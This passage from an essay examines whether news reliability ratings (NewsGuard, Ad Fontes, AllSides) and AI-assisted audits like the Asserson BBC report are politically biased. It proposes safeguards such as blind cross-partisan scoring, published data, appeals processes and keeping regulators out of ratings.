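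The FTC's competition argument doesn't depend on the ratings being unfair. Suppose three agencies place 60% of a website's advertising and agree to use the same blacklist. If the site is on the list, it loses that 60%, even if every entry is accurate. A competition regulator could properly investigate an agreement like that, but one advertiser's decision to trust NewsGuard involves no agreement between competitors.

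### Do reliability ratings act as political ratings?

In *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, the MRC's Moon (2026) calls both rating companies leftist. She examined the correlation between the outlets that Apple and Google feature and those that Ad Fontes and NewsGuard rate as highly reliable, and she treats the results as further evidence of an anti-conservative agenda.

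The worry behind this is reasonable. Raters have to decide whether a headline is misleading or whether an error is serious enough to need a correction, and they may judge their political opponents more harshly. If they do, an agency that relies on the ratings will move money from one political side to the other while believing it is only avoiding bad journalism.

NewsGuard's defenders can reply that its criteria don't include political leaning. As with Twitter's suspensions, a neutral standard will penalise one side more if that side's outlets more often fail to meet it.

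Neither a correlation between reliability and lean nor Moon's comparison can therefore settle the argument. Her result could mean that Apple's editors favoured the left, or that they valued the same practices as the raters. The Republican-only ratings in Mosleh and colleagues' Twitter study are more helpful because they make it unlikely that liberal raters account for the whole gap between the two sides, though they don't rule out bias by NewsGuard in individual cases.

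A direct test would ask raters from both political sides to score errors with the outlets' names removed. Half the raters on each side would see an error that hurts Democrats, and the other half would see an equally serious one that hurts Republicans. If the two errors received different scores, the ratings would be partly political.

### The Asserson report on the BBC

Auditors can also ask a language model to judge the coverage itself. In September 2024 a team led by the lawyer Trevor Asserson published a report on four months of BBC coverage of the war in Gaza, starting on 7 October 2023. The team used ChatGPT to help judge how sympathetic the coverage was to each side. The team alleged more than 1,500 breaches of the BBC's editorial guidelines, and found that the BBC had associated Israel with genocide 14 times as often as it did Hamas.

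The BBC questioned the report's heavy reliance on AI and its interpretation of the guidelines. It also objected that counting particular words without their context can't show whether coverage is impartial.

The objection about context is strong for the genocide figure. South Africa brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023, and the court held hearings and issued an order the following month. A broadcaster that reported the case fairly would have used "Israel" and "genocide" together many times, and there was no similar case against Hamas. The count needs a comparison, such as how often other broadcasters used the words together in the same weeks.

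Sympathy is even harder to judge. An interview with a bereaved family will make most readers feel sympathy for them, but that doesn't mean the reporter is biased. The number of such interviews may also depend on how many people have died on each side and whether reporters can reach the families. One model's labels are weak evidence here, since Gemini and DeepSeek labelled the same BBC articles about Ukraine very differently. These objections don't show that the BBC's coverage was fair. To test that, people with different views on the conflict could judge a random sample of the same reports without seeing the model's labels. An auditor could also run the name-swapping test on the model.

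### Safeguards for ratings and audits

Auditors should publish enough data for a critic to repeat the count. AllSides does this well in its Apple audit, which gives the date, headline, outlet and rating of every story. It also discloses that Mastrine leans right and Weinzierl leans left, and that the colleague who reviewed their summary is in the centre. Ad Fontes keeps its formula secret, so an outlet cannot check its own score.

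Rating companies should also show how uncertain a rating is. AllSides' six results for AP since late 2024 range from −3.72 to −2.03. A reader who sees only "Lean Left" can't know that the previous label was "Left" or that the scores behind the two labels were less than a tenth of a point apart.

Outlets need a way to appeal decisions by the services that select stories and the companies that rate outlets. In a letter to Cook on 19 February, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) asked how a publisher could challenge its exclusion from Apple News and whether Apple had audited the app for political bias. Rating companies should have to answer similar questions. An outlet should be able to see which articles lowered its score and have different reviewers reassess them. The company should then publish the decision and pass any correction on to the services and researchers that use its ratings. It should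 follow the same procedure for every outlet, so that a publisher can't get a better score by complaining loudly or threatening to sue.

Raters should come from several political sides and score the material separately before they discuss it. This won't make them agree, but it can show what they disagree about. For example, AP's reviewers agreed that AP leaned left but disagreed about how far. If a panel splits along party lines, the company should publish each group's average next to the overall score.

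Governments should stay out of the ratings. A regulator can punish a secret agreement between advertising agencies, or a specific promise that a news app has broken, without deciding which outlets are left-wing or reliable. The FTC has come close to going further. In September 2025 it restricted how Omnicom may treat publishers' political views, and five months later its chairman relied on a count based on AllSides' ratings to warn Apple about the outlets it featured.

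Such pressure can work even if no court approves it. Tani reports that Apple let the Daily Mail into its British service after the paper complained to regulators that Apple had blocked it arbitrarily. Apple may have been right to admit the paper, but a news service that expects officials to count its stories has a reason to please whichever party appoints them. A future FTC chairman could use Ferguson's three tests against an app that mostly featured Fox News.
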